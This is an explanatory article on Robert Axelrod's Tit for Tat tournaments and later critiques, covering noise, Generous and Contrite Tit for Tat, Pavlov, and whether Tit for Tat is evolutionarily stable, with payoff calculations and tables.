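# Critiques of Robert Axelrod's Tit for Tat results: noise, stability and better strategies

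## Axelrod's tournaments and what he concluded from them

Tit for Tat is a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which the same two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and defecting. A player who uses it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous around 1980, when Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, ran two computer tournaments of the game and Tit for Tat won both. Axelrod drew general lessons about cooperation from the result, and game theorists and biologists have argued ever since about how far those lessons hold.

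Axelrod's project began with a worry about nuclear war. In *Citation Classic Commentary*, Axelrod (1992) recalled that the Prisoner's Dilemma seemed to capture the tension between what is good for one party and what is good for everyone. He then read about computer chess tournaments and saw that a tournament could compare the many strategies people had proposed for the game.

### The game, and why repetition changes it

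Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma in about 1950, and Albert Tucker gave it its name. Two players choose at the same moment, neither knowing the other's choice. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), his main account of the work, Axelrod used these payoffs, which go to the player who picks the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
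| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A selfish player therefore defects either way. The other player reasons the same way, so both get 1 point when they would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

Two conditions define the game. The first, T > R > P > S, produces the dilemma. The second, 2R > T + S, makes steady cooperation more rewarding than taking turns exploiting each other. Players who took turns would average 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

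Repetition matters because a choice made now can affect what the other player does later. But if both players know which round is last, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning does not work when the players do not know which round is last, because it has to start from a known last round.

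Axelrod used w for the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It is below 1 because the relationship may end and people prefer to have things sooner. One point in every round is worth 1 + w + w² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − w). With w = 0.9, that is 10 points, so unbroken cooperation at 3 points a round is worth 30.

If w is high enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. The best reply to a player who always defects is to always defect. Another strategy, Grim, cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. The best reply to Grim is never to defect, provided w is above 1/2 with Axelrod's payoffs. These two replies differ in the first round, so no strategy can give both. Axelrod collected strategies because how well each one does depends on the others it meets.

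### The two tournaments

For the first tournament, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit strategies as computer programs. He received fourteen, from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and added a fifteenth, Random, which cooperated half the time. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself in matches of exactly 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the full tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. He scored each program by its average points per match, regardless of how many matches it won. The tournament had no noise, meaning that no program ever misplayed a move or misread its opponent's.

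In a 200-round match, each player scores 600 points if both always cooperate and 200 if both always defect. Tit for Tat, a four-line program submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with an average of 504.5. The runner-up, by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, averaged 500.4. The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last couple of rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504, while the best of the other programs averaged 401.

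The nice programs scored about 600 points against one another, so their ranking depended on how they scored against the rest. The most important of these opponents was Downing, which was designed to estimate how responsive the other player was. Its initial estimate was that the other player was not responsive at all, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for Tat punished these defections, went back to cooperating when Downing did, and scored 597 points in the match, while Grim scored 207 against Downing.

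Axelrod also found three programs that would have beaten Tit for Tat in this field if anyone had sent them in. One was Tit for Two Tats, the sample program he had mailed to entrants to show them the format. It defects only after the other player defects twice in a row, and it would have averaged 532 points. He concluded that even experts had put too little weight on forgiveness.

The second tournament was larger. Its 62 entrants had read the analysis of the first and could build those lessons into their designs, as Axelrod explained in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). With Random, there were 63 strategies. Axelrod announced that each round would have a 0.00346 chance of being the last (w = 0.99654), so that nobody could plan for a known ending. In practice he drew five match lengths beforehand, unknown to the entrants, and used the same five for every pair. Knight,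 Campbell and colleagues reran the tournament from the surviving code and, in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), give the lengths as 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds.

Anyone could have entered Tit for Tat in the second tournament, but only Rapoport did. It won again, averaging 434.7 points against 433.9 for the second-placed program. Full cooperation would have earned 453. Nice programs took fourteen of the top fifteen places and only one of the bottom fifteen.

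The biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats this time, and it came twenty-fourth. Axelrod's explanation is that some entrants had learned from the first tournament to be nice and forgiving, while others had learned to exploit nice, forgiving players. A program called Tester, for instance, defected on the first move to test the other player's response. If the other player ever retaliated, Tester cooperated once as an apology and then played Tit for Tat. Otherwise, it settled into defecting every second round. Tester never defected twice in a row against Tit for Two Tats, so Tit for Two Tats never punished it. But Tester finished only forty-sixth, because too many other opponents did punish it.

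### Winning the total without winning a match

Tit for Tat cannot outscore an opponent in any single match. The difference between the two scores changes only in rounds where one player defects alone, and it changes by T − S = 5 points each time. Tit for Tat defects once for each of the opponent's defections, in the following round. By the end of the match, the opponent has therefore defected as often as Tit for Tat, or once more if it defected in the final round. Tit for Tat finishes level or exactly five points behind.

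The match against Joss shows how this happens and how many points can be lost. Joss played Tit for Tat with one change: after the other player cooperated, it defected anyway one time in ten. In a match that Axelrod printed round by round, Joss made such a defection in round 6. Tit for Tat defected in the next round, Joss defected in the one after, and the two kept alternating. In round 25 Joss again defected after Tit for Tat had cooperated, and from then on both defected in every round. Joss won by 241 to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

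Joss did much the same to other opponents and paid for it in the total. These are average scores from the first tournament:

| Opponent | Tit for Tat's score in their matches | Opponent's score in the same matches | Opponent's average over the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 595 | 600 | 500.4 |
| Downing | 597 | 597 | 390.6 |
| Joss | 225 | 230 | 304.4 |
| Tullock | 279 | 284 | 300.5 |
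| Random | 441 | 442 | 276.3 |

Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent in any row of this table, but its average of 504.5 is higher than every figure in the last column. The opponents that beat it did so by small margins and did worse in other matches. Axelrod argued that the useful comparison is between your score and what another strategy would have scored against the same opponent.

### The ecological simulation

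A good average might still rest on easy points from weak programs that nobody would enter twice. To check this, Axelrod ran what he called an ecological simulation, in which strategies that score well become more common and strategies that score badly die out. It needed no new matches, because he already had the score of each of the 63 strategies against every other. The procedure was as follows:

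1. Give every strategy an equal share of an imaginary population.
2. Work out each strategy's average score, weighting each opponent by its current share.
3. Multiply each strategy's share by its average score, then rescale so that the shares again add up to one.
4. Repeat with the new shares.

If x is a strategy's share of the population, f is its weighted average score and F is the average of f over the whole population, its next share is x · f / F. A strategy's share grows when it scores above the population average, which keeps rising as the weak strategies disappear.

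By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the field had almost disappeared. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weaker programs. Those programs then died out, and by the thousandth generation Harrington was extinct too. Tit for Tat led slightly at the start and stayed ahead throughout, and after a thousand generations it was still growing faster than any other strategy.

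Axelrod called the simulation ecological rather than evolutionary because no new strategies appear in it; the original 63 only become more or less common. The simulation also requires stronger assumptions about the payoffs than the rest of his analysis does, because adding the same constant to T, R, P and S would change the growth rates without changing the dilemma.

As a second check, Axelrod varied the mix of opponents. He built six hypothetical versions of the second tournament, each giving one part of the field five times its original weight. Tit for Tat won five of them and came second in the sixth.

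### Four properties and four pieces of advice

Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to a combination of four properties. It is nice, which keeps it out of unnecessary conflict. It is retaliatory, answering a defection at once so that the other player learns that defecting brings no advantage. It is forgiving, punishing each defection only once so that cooperation can resume. It is also clear, so the other player can easily recognise its pattern and see that the best response is to cooperate.

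Axelrod therefore advised readers not to envy the other player's score, not to defect first, to return both cooperation and defection, and not to try to be too clever. The first point came partly from his classes, where he had students play for several dozen rounds. He told them to care only about their own totals, but they compared scores with their partners anyway, and sooner or later someone defected to get ahead. The last point was aimed at programs that calculated the best reply to the opponent's past behaviour as if that behaviour were fixed. That reasoning works for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the weather does not react to the decision, but in this game the other player reacts to each move.

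However, Axelrod wrote that if the two players are unlikely to meet again, it is better to defect straight away than to be nice.

### The stability theorem

The tournaments tested Tit for Tat against a mix of strategies. Axelrod then asked what would happen if everyone used it. He called a strategy *collectively stable* if no single newcomer with a different strategy can score more against the residents than the residents score against each other. Biologists generally use stricter definitions of stability. Axelrod proved that Tit for Tat is collectively stable if and only if w is at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

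The proof relies on the fact that Tit for Tat reacts only to the previous round. This means a newcomer's best plan against it can always be a repeating pattern of one or two moves. Constant cooperation earns what the residents earn, so the only patterns left to check are constant defection and alternating between defection and cooperation.

- **Always defecting** earns T once and P from then on, a total of T + wP/(1 − w). This is no better than the residents' R/(1 − w) when w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 with Axelrod's payoffs.
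- **Alternating defection and cooperation** earns T, S, T, S and so on, a total of (T + wS)/(1 − w²). This is no better than R/(1 − w) when w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3.

The threshold is the larger number, 2/3. At w = 0.9, a newcomer among Tit for Tat players gets 30 points by cooperating, 26.3 by alternating between defection and cooperation, and 14 by always defecting. At w = 0.6 the figures are 7.5, 7.8 and 6.5, so alternating scores highest.

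Always defecting is also collectively stable, whatever the value of w, because a lone cooperator among defectors has nobody to cooperate with. Axelrod showed that cooperators can still invade if they arrive in a group. With w = 0.9, defectors earn 10 points from each other. A Tit for Tat player earns 9 from a defector and 30 from another Tit for Tat player, so Tit for Tat does better when more than one in 21 of its meetings, about 5 per cent, are with other Tit for Tat players. Arriving in a group does not help defectors invade a nice strategy in the same way, because Axelrod proved that a nice strategy that can keep out a single newcomer can keep out a group of any size. He compared the result to a ratchet, because cooperation can get into a population of defectors and does not slip back once established.

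### What Axelrod claimed, and what others claimed for him

Axelrod's work reached a wide public early through Douglas Hofstadter's column in *Scientific American*. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Hofstadter (1983) announced that someone had now shown "rigorously and definitively", through a computer tournament, that cooperation can emerge among egoists. This wording conflates the theorems, which are certain given their assumptions, with the tournaments, which are evidence about how particular programs fared against each other. Hofstadter corrected the impression in the next sentence, where the theorems come after the tournament, and the column also explains that no strategy is best in all circumstances.

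Axelrod himself called simulation a second-best technique wherever a proof is possible, because a pattern found in some runs may fail under untested conditions (*On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, 2000). He added that good advice depends on the exact conditions in which a player will use a strategy.

Axelrod never said that Tit for Tat was the best way to play, and in his 1984 book he denied that it was "the ideal strategy" and listed its weaknesses. When two players both answer in kind, one defection can set off endless retaliation. Tit for Tat is also too forgiving of a player who moves at random. To fix the first problem, Axelrod suggested returning "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". Later in the book he applied the idea to the Cold War, citing a proposal that the United States move one division to Europe for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised. He thought that a response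 slightly smaller than the provocation would often make cooperation more stable.

Axelrod called the reciprocity of strategies like Tit for Tat "extraordinarily robust" and recommended his four rules to national leaders. He also held that cooperation based on reciprocity, once established in a population where the future matters enough, can withstand any less cooperative strategy.

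## What mistakes do to Tit for Tat, and strategies that recover from them

Axelrod's tournaments had no noise. Once mistakes are possible, a single one is enough to break up cooperation between two Tit for Tat players. Suppose that A means to cooperate in round 4 but defects by accident (C is cooperation, D defection):

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's move** | C | D (accident) | C | D | C | D |
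| **B's move** | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| **Points, A / B** | 3 / 3 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 5 / 0 |

In round 5, B copies A's accidental defection. A cooperates in that round but copies B's defection in round 6, and the two keep taking turns defecting. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The same echo appeared in the match against Joss, but Joss defected by design, while here both players follow the winning strategy apart from one slip.

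A second mistake can end the echo or make it worse. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, both players cooperate in that round and the echo ends. If the player who was about to cooperate defects instead, both defect and keep copying each other's defections until a third mistake.

If each player has a small chance ε of making a mistake in each round, the pair leaves mutual cooperation at a rate of about 2ε a round, since either player may slip. It leaves the alternating pattern at the same rate, moving to mutual cooperation or mutual defection with equal probability. It also leaves mutual defection at this rate, always for the alternating pattern. Over a long match, the pair therefore spends half its time alternating and a quarter in each of the other two conditions. All four outcomes are equally frequent, so each player averages (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points a round,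 the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

A lower error rate ε delays the collapse but does not make it less severe. At 1 per cent, the chance that a player cooperates in round n is ½ + ½(0.98)ⁿ, which is 91 per cent in round 10 and 57 per cent in round 100. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that Tit for Tat's performance deteriorates drastically even when noise is arbitrarily low. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation* (2023), Axelrod calls this the most important criticism of his work and says Molander was the first, to his knowledge, to make it.

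The figure of 2.25 may be too high, because it depends on players being as likely to cooperate by mistake as to defect by mistake. The mathematician Karl Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, points out that a person who wants to give may find that the money has run out, while few people give out of absent-mindedness. If the only possible mistake is failing to cooperate, two Tit for Tat players who are both defecting can never return to cooperation, so they end up with 1 point a round.

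Mistakes also differ in who knows about them. In an error of execution, a player makes the wrong move and both players see it. In an error of perception, a player cooperates but the other sees a defection. Both hurt Tit for Tat equally, because it copies the last move it saw, so a misread move starts the same echo as a wrong one. Whether some of the repairs work depends on the kind of error.

### Forgiving a share of defections

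Molander proposed adding some unconditional generosity, which he found possible without risk of exploitation. Generous Tit for Tat always returns cooperation but randomly leaves a fixed share of defections unpunished. The randomness prevents opponents from learning which defections will go unpunished, which Tester was able to do against Tit for Two Tats.

How large can the share be? Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, a review of the field, gives the rate that Martin Nowak and Sigmund derived for very long matches:

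q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)]

With Axelrod's payoffs the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so q = 1/3. Each term rules out one way of exploiting forgiveness, and the same two ways set the limits in Axelrod's stability theorem.

- **Always defecting** earns T when forgiven and P otherwise, an average of P + q(T − P). This stays at or below R as long as q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P), or 1/2.
- **Alternating defection and cooperation** earns T in the first round of each pair. In the second it earns R if the player has been forgiven and S if not. The total stays at or below 2R as long as q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), or 1/3.

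Against a player who forgave 40 per cent of defections, an opponent who alternated between cooperating and defecting would average 3.1 points a round, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

The effect of generosity can be calculated from the long-run rate, s, at which two identical players cooperate. Let p be the probability that each cooperates after the other's cooperation, and q′ the probability after the other's defection, with mistakes included. Then s = ps + q′(1 − s), which gives Sigmund's formula s = q′/(1 − p + q′). At 1 per cent error, Generous Tit for Tat has p = 0.99 and q′ = (1/3)(0.99) + (2/3)(0.01) = 0.337, so s is 97 per cent. Tit for Tat has the same p but q′ = 0.01, so s is 50 per cent. The table also includes a more cautious version of Generous Tit for Tat that forgives one defection in ten.

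| Share of defections forgiven | Cooperation between two such players, 1% error | Points per round for each | Points per round for a constant defector against it, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tit for Tat) | 50% | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| One in ten | 92% | 2.91 | 1.40 |
| One in three | 97% | 2.97 | 2.33 |

Forgiving one defection in ten brings most of the gain, and Axelrod suggested that rate in 1984 as "nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". Raising the rate to one in three adds only 0.06 points when two forgiving players meet, but it gives a constant defector nearly a full point more. One in three is therefore the most a player can safely forgive, and a player who expects many defectors has reason to forgive far fewer.

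Axelrod saw the danger of forgiving too much at a US–Soviet conference in 1988, where he had two participants play in front of an audience. He told them that each move had a one-in-six chance of going wrong. The American, Catherine Kelleher, deliberately defected in the first round and cooperated only three times in nine moves. The Soviet player, Sergei Blagovolin, cooperated five times and assumed that most of her defections were errors. Kelleher said afterwards that she had expected him to. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that noise gives a deliberate defector an excuse, which the formula does not account for.

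### Why Generous Tit for Tat needs Tit for Tat first

In 1992 Nowak and Sigmund tested whether generosity could spread in a mixed population. They described each strategy by two numbers, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated and the chance after the other player defected. They drew 99 strategies at random and added one close to Tit for Tat, (0.99, 0.01). All 100 started with equal shares of the population and then competed much as in Axelrod's ecological simulation.

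At first the strategies closest to constant defection took over by exploiting the indiscriminate cooperators. As Brembs recounts, they then had few cooperators left to exploit and earned little from one another. The near-copy of Tit for Tat, which had survived in small numbers, lost almost nothing to defectors and did well with its own kind, so it spread and drove the defectors out. A more generous strategy, which forgave defections about one third of the time, then displaced it.

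A calculation for long matches with Axelrod's payoffs shows why the order matters. Without errors, Generous Tit for Tat earns only 0.67 points a round from a constant defector, while defectors earn 1 from each other, so it spreads among them only if it already makes up more than a third of the population. Tit for Tat loses only the first round to a defector, so it can spread from a very small share of the population. Once the defectors are gone and mistakes are the main problem, Generous Tit for Tat does better. At a 1 per cent error rate, Tit for Tat players earn 2.25 points a round from each other, while a Generous Tit for Tat newcomer earns 2.92 from them.

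Sigmund therefore describes Tit for Tat as a catalyst, without which the generous strategy could never displace defectors. This is a smaller role than it had in Axelrod's ecological simulation, where it led from start to finish. The researchers put the near-copy of Tit for Tat into the population, so we can't learn from the run how often such a strategy would arise by chance.

### Accepting a deserved punishment

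Generous Tit for Tat forgives deliberate defections along with accidental ones. Contrite Tit for Tat avoids this by keeping track of who is at fault. In Sigmund's version, both players begin in good standing. A player loses it by defecting against someone in good standing and regains it by cooperating. The strategy then has three states:

- **Both players have the same standing:** cooperate.
- **Only the other player is in good standing:** cooperate, and accept the other's defection without hitting back.
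- **Only you are in good standing:** defect.

After the same accident in round 4, A is in bad standing and B is not, so in round 5 A cooperates while B defects. B's defection is justified, so B stays in good standing, and A's cooperation returns A to good standing. In round 6 both cooperate. Each player earns 5 points over rounds 4 and 5 instead of 6. A constant defector can still take advantage of the strategy only once.

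Contrite Tit for Tat fails when a player misperceives a move, because the players then disagree about what happened. Suppose that A cooperates in round 4 but B sees a defection. B punishes A in round 5. A believes it has done nothing wrong, so it treats B's move as unjustified and punishes it in round 6. B thinks the matter was settled in round 5, so it sees A's punishment as a new offence. The two then retaliate in turn, as ordinary Tit for Tat players would, each convinced of being in the right. Contrition therefore helps only when players know they have made a mistake, whereas Generous Tit for Tat ends this kind of retaliation as easily as any other.

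### Pavlov

Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, replaces reciprocity with a rule based on the player's own last payoff. The player repeats the last move after either of the two higher payoffs, T or R, and changes it after P or S. The player therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

When A defects by accident in round 4, A gets 5 points and B gets 0, so in round 5 A keeps defecting and B switches to defection. Both then get 1 point and switch back to cooperation in round 6. Recovery from a misread move takes one round longer.

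Pavlov also exploits players who cooperate unconditionally. After an accidental defection against such a player, it collects 5 points and keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. If errors are rare, the pair spends half its time in mutual cooperation and half with Pavlov exploiting the other player, so Pavlov averages 4 points per round and the cooperator 1.5. This protects the population by keeping unconditional cooperators from spreading. Among Tit for Tat players, they can multiply unchecked until defectors arrive and exploit them. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, attribute Pavlov's success to its ability to correct mistakes and exploit unconditional cooperators.

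Pavlov is weak against a player who always defects. It defects and gets 1 point, switches to cooperation and gets 0, then switches back. It averages 0.5 points a round, while the defector averages 3. Anatol Rapoport, who submitted Tit for Tat to Axelrod's tournaments, had described Pavlov with Albert Chammah in 1965, and they named it Simpleton.

Pavlov nevertheless did well in Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 simulations. Strategies could respond to both players' last moves, so each was defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each of the possible previous payoffs R, S, T and P. Each of the 40 runs began with a population that cooperated half the time, whatever happened. About once every hundred generations, a small group with a new, randomly chosen strategy joined the population. Rules close to Pavlov came out ahead in more than 80 per cent of the runs.

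The dominant strategy could change several times in a single run. In one that Brembs reproduces, a strategy close to constant defection dominated until about generation 92,000, when a Tit for Tat-like strategy invaded. A more generous version then replaced it. Even more forgiving strategies drifted in, and defectors exploited them. Tit for Tat displaced the defectors a second time, and was then replaced by a Pavlov-like rule that lasted until generation 10 million.

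That final rule differed slightly from Pavlov, cooperating after mutual defection about 95 per cent of the time instead of always. The difference matters because, with Axelrod's payoffs, a constant defector averages 3 points a round against pure Pavlov, exactly what Pavlov players get from each other without errors. Against the final rule, the defector averages about 2.94.

Pavlov's success therefore depends on the payoffs and on which other strategies are present. Sigmund works through a game in which each player can pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit. When the benefit was two and a half times the cost, a population choosing among Pavlov, unconditional cooperation and constant defection ended up with 80 per cent defectors on average. With Tit for Tat as a fourth option, Pavlov reached 50 per cent. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016),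 Baek, Jeong and colleagues compared all sixteen rules that react in a fixed way to the last round, with a 1 per cent error rate. When cooperation cost a fifth of the benefit it gave, Pavlov was the most common rule, at 26 per cent. When it cost three fifths, Pavlov fell to 7.8 per cent, while constant defection reached 26.6 per cent and Grim 21.6 per cent.

### Tournaments with noise, and Axelrod's replies

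These simulations used strategies that can be described with a few numbers. In 1991, Jonathan Bendor, Roderick Kramer and Suzanne Stout returned to Axelrod's own method, a computer tournament, and added noise. Tit for Tat did rather poorly. The strategies that did well were generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did.

Axelrod then tested strategies for recovering from mistakes against the 63 rules from his second tournament. By 1993 he had a program that could run all 63 with an adjustable amount of noise, which he describes in *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)*. He and Jianzhong Wu, a postdoctoral fellow, added four strategies: a Tit for Tat that forgave 10 per cent of defections, Contrite Tit for Tat, Pavlov, and a generous version of Pavlov.

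In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that the generous and contrite versions of Tit for Tat coped well with noise, but neither version of Pavlov did. When they let successful strategies spread over many generations, Pavlov died out and Contrite Tit for Tat came to dominate. They concluded that generosity works very well among players who have not adapted to noise, that contrition works even better among players who have, and that Pavlov is "not robust".

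Their verdict on contrition needs qualifying because the 1995 paper describes noise as random errors in carrying out a choice, which contrition can handle. In his memoir, Axelrod writes of players misunderstanding each other and says in a note that the contrite version also worked when the noise came from faulty execution. Sigmund's analysis gives little reason to expect contrition to work as well when players misread each other's moves.

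Pavlov's poor results are also consistent with the 1993 simulations. The second tournament contained many programs that tested their opponents and exploited any weakness, and Pavlov is easily exploited by an opponent that keeps defecting. In Nowak and Sigmund's runs, it typically took over after Tit for Tat had removed the defectors. Wu and Axelrod's test is therefore more relevant to choosing a strategy for unknown opponents, while the simulations bear on what may last in a population that already cooperates.

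Axelrod raises further objections to the 1993 simulations in his memoir. They gave distant payoffs the same weight as immediate ones, which he considers unrealistic. They allowed only strategies that look back one round. They also let new strategies appear anywhere in the permitted range, whereas a mutant in evolution is usually a small variation on an existing strategy. The first objection is especially strong with Axelrod's payoffs, because a Pavlov player who deliberately defects once gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. Any discounting of the future therefore makes the defection profitable.

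Axelrod concedes that mistakes are a problem for Tit for Tat and wishes he had "fully appreciated this basic drawback to simple reciprocity earlier", though he recalls advising players in 1984 to respond with slightly less than the provocation. He also maintains that the criticisms left his basic arguments intact. This is fair for reciprocity in general, because both of the modified strategies that did well in his test are versions of Tit for Tat. It is harder to accept for his advice to return every defection, since two players who follow it in a long match with a 1 per cent error rate earn a quarter less than they would from steady cooperation.

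## Whether Tit for Tat is evolutionarily stable

Axelrod's stability theorem shows that, if w is high enough, no newcomer can score more against Tit for Tat players than they score against each other. But if nobody makes mistakes, any other nice strategy scores exactly the same, because no one in the population ever defects. Whether Tit for Tat counts as stable depends on how a definition of stability treats these ties.

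Kuhn (2025), in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, states the competing definitions in one notation, in which V(i,j) is the total payoff strategy i earns against strategy j. Suppose all residents play i and a few newcomers play j. Both groups mostly meet residents, so V(i,i) and V(j,i) matter most. Meetings with newcomers decide the outcome only if those two values are equal.

| Definition | What must hold for every newcomer j |
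|---|---|
| Collective stability (Axelrod) | V(i,i) ≥ V(j,i) |
| Evolutionary stability (Maynard Smith) | V(i,i) > V(j,i), or the two are equal and V(i,j) > V(j,j) |
| Condition used by Boyd and Lorberbaum | V(i,i) > V(j,i), or the two are equal and V(i,k) ≥ V(j,k) for every strategy k |

With w = 0.9, Tit for Tat and a player who always cooperates each score 30, whether they meet their own kind or each other. Tit for Tat therefore passes Axelrod's test but fails Maynard Smith's, which requires residents to score strictly higher than invaders against residents or, if they tie there, against invaders. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein with showing in 1984 that no strategy in the repeated game passes Maynard Smith's test.

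A newcomer that only ties with Tit for Tat has no advantage over it, but Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that selection can favour such a newcomer when a third strategy is present.

### Two newcomers against Tit for Tat

In their example, which Brembs sets out, the newcomers are Tit for Two Tats and Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With w = 0.9 and Axelrod's payoffs, the player in each row earns:

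| | Against Tit for Tat | Against Tit for Two Tats | Against Suspicious Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| **Tit for Two Tats** | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| **Suspicious Tit for Tat** | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

Tit for Tat retaliates against the suspicious player's opening defection, and the two then take turns defecting. Tit for Two Tats does not retaliate, so both players cooperate from the second round on. It earns nothing in the first round and 27 points after that. Tit for Two Tats does as well as Tit for Tat among residents and better against the suspicious player, so it spreads whenever suspicious players are present.

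If suspicious players make up 1 per cent of the population and shares grow as in Axelrod's ecological simulation, Tit for Two Tats gains only about a tenth of 1 per cent on Tit for Tat in each generation. Starting from a share of 1 per cent, it would need roughly 4,000 generations to match Tit for Tat's share. Suspicious players would also need a continuing source, which Brembs suggests is recurrent mutation, because they earn only 26.3 points among Tit for Tat players and would otherwise die out.

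Suspicious Tit for Tat can in turn invade Tit for Two Tats, because it earns 32 points against Tit for Two Tats players, who earn 30 from each other. In a population of Tit for Tat and Tit for Two Tats, suspicious players can spread once Tit for Two Tats exceeds about 65 per cent. If only Tit for Two Tats and Suspicious Tit for Tat remain, they settle at about nine Tit for Two Tats players to one suspicious player, and both strategies average 29.7 points. A Tit for Tat player entering that mix would average 29.3, so Tit for Tat could not re-establish itself.

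### Why every pure strategy has the same weakness

Boyd and Lorberbaum proved that this can happen to any pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random. Brembs gives the condition as

w > min[(T − R)/(T − P), (P − S)/(R − S)]

With Axelrod's payoffs, the two terms are 1/2 and 1/3, so w must be above 1/3. Axelrod's theorem requires w to be at least 2/3, so their result applies wherever his does.

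Each term is the value of w above which a player does better by cooperating now, if doing so brings steady cooperation later instead of steady defection. If the other player is cooperating in the current round, the player gets R instead of T in that round and gains overall when w is above (T − R)/(T − P). If the other player is defecting, the player gets S instead of P and gains overall when w is above (P − S)/(R − S).

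The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. Two copies of a pure strategy always produce the same sequence of moves. For Tit for Tat, this is unbroken cooperation.
2. A newcomer can make the same moves in that sequence but react differently if someone departs from it. Among residents nobody departs from it, so the newcomer earns exactly what they do.
3. Another strategy can depart from the sequence at the right point and then treat the newcomer better than it treats the residents.

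Boyd and Lorberbaum concluded that their result cast doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about the evolution of reciprocity. But the result applies equally to constant defection, so it gives no reason to expect defectors to last longer than cooperators.

### What mistakes change

The proof that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable depends on reactions that players of the established strategy never use. If players keep making mistakes, every reaction is eventually used, and a newcomer who reacts badly loses points. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that a pure strategy can then be stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Constant defection has this property, and so does a modified version of Tit for Tat.

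Tit for Tat is not the best reply to itself after a mistake. If you and another Tit for Tat player are cooperating and the other player defects by accident, they will cooperate in the next round because you just did. If you retaliate and then go on playing Tit for Tat, you get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 26.3 points at w = 0.9. If you let the defection pass, you get 30. Forgiving scores more whenever w is above (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3, which is also Axelrod's threshold for collective stability. Above that threshold, Tit for Tat can keep newcomers out, but retaliating against another Tit for Tat player scores less than forgiving.

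Mistakes make Tit for Tat less stable. Without errors, an unconditional cooperator scores as well against Tit for Tat players as they do against each other. In a long match with a 1 per cent error rate, it averages 2.96 points a round against them, while they average 2.25 against each other.

Contrite Tit for Tat, which accepts punishment for its own slips, passes Boyd's test. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, credit the proof to Robert Sugden's work of 1986. The method is to list every situation two players can be in and check whether following the rule pays better than departing from it. With w = 0.9, and ignoring further mistakes because they are rare, the totals are:

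| Your situation | The rule's move | Total if you follow it | Total if you depart once, then return to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players have the same standing | Cooperate | 30 | 29.3 |
| Only the other player is in good standing | Cooperate | 27 | 25.3 |
| Only you are in good standing | Defect | 32 | 30 |

If no single departure from the rule raises a player's score, no series of departures does either. The rule's advantage over departing is smallest when both players have the same standing, and in that case the rule is best only if w is above 2/3. As the last row shows, unconditional cooperators cannot accumulate among contrite players because they miss out on 2 points each time a contrite player defects by mistake. These results hold only for mistakes in making a move, since misreading a move still leads contrite players to retaliate against each other.

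Pavlov's stability depends on whether a player gains by deliberately defecting once against another Pavlov player. Boerlijst and colleagues give the stability condition as T + wP < R + wR, which they credit to Harrington and Axelrod. They also use a shorter test, 2R > T + P, which is the same condition with w = 1.

With Axelrod's payoffs, the shorter test gives a tie, and Pavlov fails the full condition for every w below 1. If T were 4 instead of 5, Pavlov would be stable for any w above 1/2.

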